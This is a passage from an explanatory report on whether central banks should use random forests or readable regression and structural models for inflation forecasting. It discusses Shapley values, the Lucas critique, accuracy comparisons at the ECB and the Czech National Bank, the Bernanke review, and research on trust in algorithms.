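| Explain the forecast to a committee | From the coefficients | With extra tools, such as Shapley values | As an economic story that depends on the model's assumptions |
| Try a different oil price | Yes, if the link is stable | Only within the range of past data | Yes |
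| Try a new monetary policy | Unreliable | Unreliable | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| Account for an error | Partly | Partly, with extra tools | Yes, but the answer depends on the assumptions |

Even the oil scenario is harder with a forest that has many predictors, because the economist has to decide how each of the others would change along with the oil price. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 predictors, including fuel prices, producer prices and expectations.

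To account for an error in a regression that relied on assumed values for its predictors, the economist can split it as

$$y-\hat y=\sum_k b_k\,(x_k-\hat x_k)+e$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the value she assumed for predictor k, $x_k$ is the actual value, and e is the unexplained part. Suppose she forecast 2% inflation and it turned out to be 5%. She had assumed a constant oil price, but it rose by 60%, and with a coefficient of 0.02 that explains 1.2 points. Unemployment was one point lower than she assumed, and with a coefficient of −0.3 that explains another 0.3. The other 1.5 points remain unexplained.

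She can do much the same with a forest by rerunning it with the actual values and using Shapley values to divide the change in the forecast among the inputs. Neither method explains the last 1.5 points. A structural model would attribute them to specific shocks, such as a loss of supply, but a model with other assumptions might attribute them to different shocks. The split doesn't help with the direct forecasts in most of the forest studies, because these forecasts use only data from the forecast date and have no assumed values to correct.

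### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may change under another, because people adapt to the new policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a correct estimate can become wrong when policy changes. In the earlier interest-rate example, by contrast, the effect stayed the same but the regression estimated it incorrectly.

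Suppose inflation follows

$$\pi_t=\pi^e_t-0.5\,(u_t-5)$$

where $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation that firms expect and $u_t$ is the unemployment rate. For years the central bank has let inflation drift, so firms expect last year's rate to continue. A regression on past inflation and unemployment then fits the data perfectly.

Inflation is now 6%, and the bank wants 2%. According to the regression, unemployment must stay at 7% for four years to get there. But if the bank announces a 2% target and firms believe it, expected inflation falls to 2%, and actual inflation falls with it while unemployment stays at 5%. A forest trained on the same history would draw on past years with 6% inflation and 5% unemployment, so it would forecast about 6%, as the regression does. A time-ordered test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because every month in it came from the period of the old policy.

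A structural model has a separate equation for expectations, which the economist can change. If she assumes that all firms believe the announcement, the model forecasts 2% inflation. If she assumes that only half do, average expected inflation is 4%, and the model forecasts 4% inflation. She can see which assumption leads to each forecast, but she can't use the model to determine which assumption is right.

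The critique doesn't rule out ordinary forecasting with a regression or a forest, as long as the bank keeps responding to the economy in the usual way. Large shocks can cause a similar problem even when policy doesn't change. The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in a March 2026 speech that recent shocks were changing the economy's structure and making traditional forecasts less reliable.

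Structural models can fail too. Aleš Michl became governor of the Czech National Bank in July 2022, when inflation was 17.5% and the bank's interest rate was 7%. In *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, Michl (2026) says the bank's DSGE model implied that the rate should rise to 8%, 9%, 10% or even higher. The board kept it at 7%, and inflation reached 2% in February 2024. Michl concludes that the previous generation of DSGE models failed. One reason he gives is that the model ignored Czech firms' switch to borrowing in euros, which weakened the effect of domestic interest rates.

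The fall in inflation is weak evidence against the model's advice, because world commodity prices were also falling and nobody knows what would have happened at 10%. The board couldn't have used a random forest to answer its question either, because the bank's interest rate had averaged 0.6% in the ten years before the pandemic, leaving few examples of high rates in recent data.

### The case for letting accuracy decide

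Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that a simple model that predicts poorly gives questionable information about the world, however easy it is to read. A bad inflation forecast can leave interest rates too low while prices climb, or too high while people lose their jobs, and a readable equation doesn't make up for that harm. A central bank's rate-setting committee can still reject a random forest's forecast, so it keeps control of the decision.

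Official staff projections, the usual alternative, are not very transparent either. In *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) found that their forest's forecasts were strikingly similar to the staff projections, although most of the staff's models are linear. They suggest that expert judgement adds some mild non-linearity to the projections. That judgement can't be read in an equation or rerun on data from 2015 to see how well it would have done, whereas anyone with a forest's code and data can inspect its rules and rerun it with the same result each time.

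Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, add that such models may reduce the need for judgement that makes up for the limits of traditional models. A committee that already accepts "the staff thought 0.3 points more was reasonable" as an explanation seems to have little reason to reject a random forest with Shapley values, particularly if economists have tested those values against outcomes.

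### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations added to a black-box model afterwards. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't easily tell which.

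Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She argues that when the predictors are meaningful quantities, a readable model can usually do about as well after careful work on the data. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

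Her best-known examples come from criminal justice, where a judge may refuse someone bail or parole partly because of a score the person can't check. An inflation forecast, by contrast, is one of many inputs to a committee's decision, and no individual has a case to appeal. Shapley values also add up exactly to the forecast, so the complaint about mismatched explanations applies to them less directly. They can still mislead, because two models with identical Shapley values today can respond differently when the oil price changes.

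A more serious difficulty is that the explanation can depend on the model's design. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) uses two neural-network designs to estimate, from 122 economic series, the trend in US inflation that best predicts the next year's inflation. In both, the estimated trend rose sharply after the pandemic began. The Shapley values for one design attribute the rise mainly to the recovery in activity and the labour market, while those for the other attribute it to the surge in money and credit in 2020. Each set of values exactly explains its own network, but a committee using both would have two different explanations of why inflation was rising.

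Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model. Readable regressions can disagree in the same way when their predictors are correlated, but an economist can find the disagreement more easily by comparing two short equations line by line. During the surge, the networks' forecasts were only about as accurate as an autoregression's, and under Rudin's weaker proposal a bank would have to disclose this.

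### Is the gain in accuracy large enough to matter?

Suppose a central bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts have normally distributed errors, with an RMSE of one percentage point. The forecasts miss by more than a point 31.7% of the time. If a random forest lowers the RMSE by 3%, its average lead over ridge regression in the American data for 1990–2000, such misses occur 30.3% of the time. A bank that makes four forecasts a year would then avoid one about every 17 years. If the forest lowers the RMSE by 13%, its lead over ridge for whole-year inflation, the bank would avoid one about every four years. The larger improvement would justify some loss of transparency, but the smaller one would justify very little.

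However, a ridge regression with 500 predictors isn't readable either. A bank that wants an equation it can explain has to compare the forest with a short model, such as an AR model. In the American monthly data up to 2015, a calm period, the forest had a moderate average lead of 7% to 9% over the AR model. In the quarterly data since 2021, when forecasts mattered most, the forest's errors were 16% to 22% larger than the AR model's.

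Blaha and colleagues forecast monthly Czech inflation with a quantile regression forest, like the one tested on the euro area. Their preferred version combines five forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and updates their weights using the latest 12 months of errors. The table compares RMSEs from time-ordered tests with forecasts from 2011 onwards. The linear column shows the best of four benchmarks at each horizon.

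| Horizon | Best linear benchmark | Forest, average outcome | Forest, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.669 |
| 6 months | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.661 |
| 9 months | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.712 |
| 12 months | 0.659 | 0.700 | 0.662 |

The preferred version of the forest beats the best linear benchmark by 5% to 8% at three to nine months and roughly ties with it at 12 months. The forest's ordinary average ranges from 2% better than the benchmark to 6% worse. Most of the gain therefore comes from the updated weights rather than the trees, and the comparison doesn't apply those weights to a linear model. Updating the weights also adds a step that a committee has to understand.

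### Forests at the ECB and the Czech National Bank

Since the end of 2022, ECB staff have used a quantile regression forest with 60 predictors to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to judge the risks around the official projection. Reuters' *ECB's AI model shows inflation falling faster than expected* reports that in February 2024 the bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, publicly showed the forest's forecast next to the official one. The forest predicted lower inflation, with a very wide range of possible outcomes.

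In a blog post, Arce and colleagues compare the forest's range with the official projection for core inflation in 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, most or all of the range was above the projection, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. In the other two quarters, the projection was nearer the middle of the range and nearer the outcome. This is encouraging, but someone choosing two of the four quarters at random would pick the two with the larger errors one time in six. Staff also update the forest several times a quarter, so some of its ranges used newer data than the projection did. Two of the post's four writers helped to develop the model.

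The bank's economists are fairly cautious about the forest and treat it as a complement to their linear models. Arce and colleagues report that wages and firms' expected selling prices were the main forces behind revisions to the core projections in 2025, but Lenza and colleagues warn that the forest's Shapley values don't capture economic causes.

When the ECB revised its short-term models for GDP, it kept linear equations as the main ones. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) explains that these equations predict GDP growth from output in industry, services and construction. The bank preferred them because they are easy to estimate, interpret and communicate, and because they forecast better than the other models. Staff can also show how much each data release changed the forecast. A random forest is an experimental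 addition to the set of models. In this case the bank didn't have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, although official projections that included judgement were more accurate still.

Michl, the Czech National Bank's governor and a co-author of the Czech inflation paper, makes stronger claims. He says that the paper's forest "is not a black box" because the results show where inflation risks come from, and that it helps the bank see what it can and can't influence. The paper doesn't support the second claim. It describes the Shapley results as "descriptive rather than causal" and reports them only for broad groups of predictors, because the individual ones are too closely correlated. Blaha and colleagues also say that structural models remain valuable for their discipline and coherent economic story.

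The forest's estimate of risk failed during the surge, when Czech inflation rose above the 95th percentile of the forest's six-month forecasts. Even without being able to read every tree, Blaha and colleagues could attribute this failure to the training data, which came mostly from years of low and stable inflation.

The bank has better evidence on forests from forecasting GDP growth in the current quarter. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has since 2023 compared a 1,000-tree forest's live forecasts with those its economists made on the same day from the same data. The forest's average error was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the economists, who combined all the bank's models with their judgement. The test covers only about 15 quarters, but all the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. If the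 result holds for inflation, a forest's main benefit might be saving staff time.

The Czech National Bank has also tested language models, which are much harder to interpret than a random forest. The bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* reports an RMSE of 5.28 for OpenAI's o1 when forecasting inflation a year ahead, compared with 5.48 for the bank's core model. A language model's training text may have included the actual inflation figures, so leakage is a concern here as well.

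### What the Bernanke review asked for

The Bank of England's experience suggests that a central bank can face scrutiny over its forecasts even when they are about as accurate as the alternatives. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* describes how the Bank badly underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise UK inflation. It suggests that the Bank probably relied too heavily on the assumption that people would continue to expect low inflation. Despite the large recent errors, a formal evaluation in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks.

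In 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's key model, according to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*. The published forecast mixed staff projections with the views of the interest-rate committee, so possibly nobody fully believed it.

The Bank of England (2024) groups Bernanke's 12 recommendations under three aims: better data, software and models; a forecast process that supports the committee's decisions; and clearer communication with the public. The second aim includes learning from past errors and measuring risks. The Bank committed to acting on all 12. Capital Economics' *Bernanke puts the boot in, but BoE won’t project interest rates* adds that Bernanke wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to use alternative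 scenarios instead of fan charts, which show a range of probabilities around that forecast.

A quantile forest could help the Bank to measure risks, but it produces much the same kind of information as a fan chart. The review emphasises scenarios, which forests handle worst, especially when they involve a change of policy. It is therefore a reason to invest in structural models and clear explanations at least as much as in machine learning. The economist Tomasz Wieladek was less keen on scenarios, and warned that interest-rate guidance built on them might raise UK risk premia, the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. His warning appears in a collection of responses that Aikman and Barwell introduced in *The Bernanke Review*.

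### How common is this?

Few central banks seem to have gone as far as the Czech bank or the ECB. The Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central-bank statisticians hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed 60 jurisdictions in late 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of respondents had several AI applications in full production, 63% were developing pilot projects or had limited applications in production, and 12% had none. Central banks expected AI to affect cyber security, statistics and research more than monetary policy.

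The banks surveyed rated several risks, including explainability, but their top concerns were privacy, cyber security and bias. About a third had a policy on using AI, and only 5% had published one. The survey covers everything from chatbots to fraud detection, so these answers are weak evidence of how banks view random forests in particular. For example, a bank worried about staff pasting confidential text into a chatbot would put privacy first.

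*Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), published by the central banking think tank OMFIF, includes a survey from the same year in which 61% of central banks said that AI did not yet meaningfully support their operations. OMFIF adds that central banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. The Czech and euro-area random forests are partial exceptions, since policymakers see their forecasts before setting interest rates.

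### Do explanations make people trust a forecast?

Trust in a central bank's forecast can affect inflation. In the Lucas example, the 2% target worked without raising unemployment only because firms believed it. Central bankers often say that transparency produces this trust. In the speech *Artificial intelligence*, Cipollone (2024), a member of the ECB's executive board, argues that trust in AI tools for statistics comes from first understanding them, and that humans must stay in control to keep the public's trust. Both claims are plausible, but he offers no measurements to support them.

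In experiments on other kinds of forecast, such as predicting students' success, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015). People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In a 2018 follow-up, however, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Central-bank staff already make such adjustments, which may help explain why they accept forests as one input among several.

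*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A committee of economists may therefore react differently from the public.

In the most relevant experiment on readability, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). Some saw a regression with two predictors and its coefficients, while others saw one with eight predictors or with the coefficients hidden. People who saw the short equation with its coefficients were better at working out what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions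 significantly more closely, and seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

If that result carries over to inflation, publishing a readable equation could help people understand a forecast without increasing their trust in it or helping them catch its errors. It may not, because a committee has weeks to study a forecast and a staff to question. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2023) studied inflation forecasts in the laboratory and found that a central bank's recent accuracy affected how much people relied on its projections. None of these experiments compared an inflation forecast from a random forest with one from a regression, or tested whether Shapley values change how much a committee or the public trusts a forecast.
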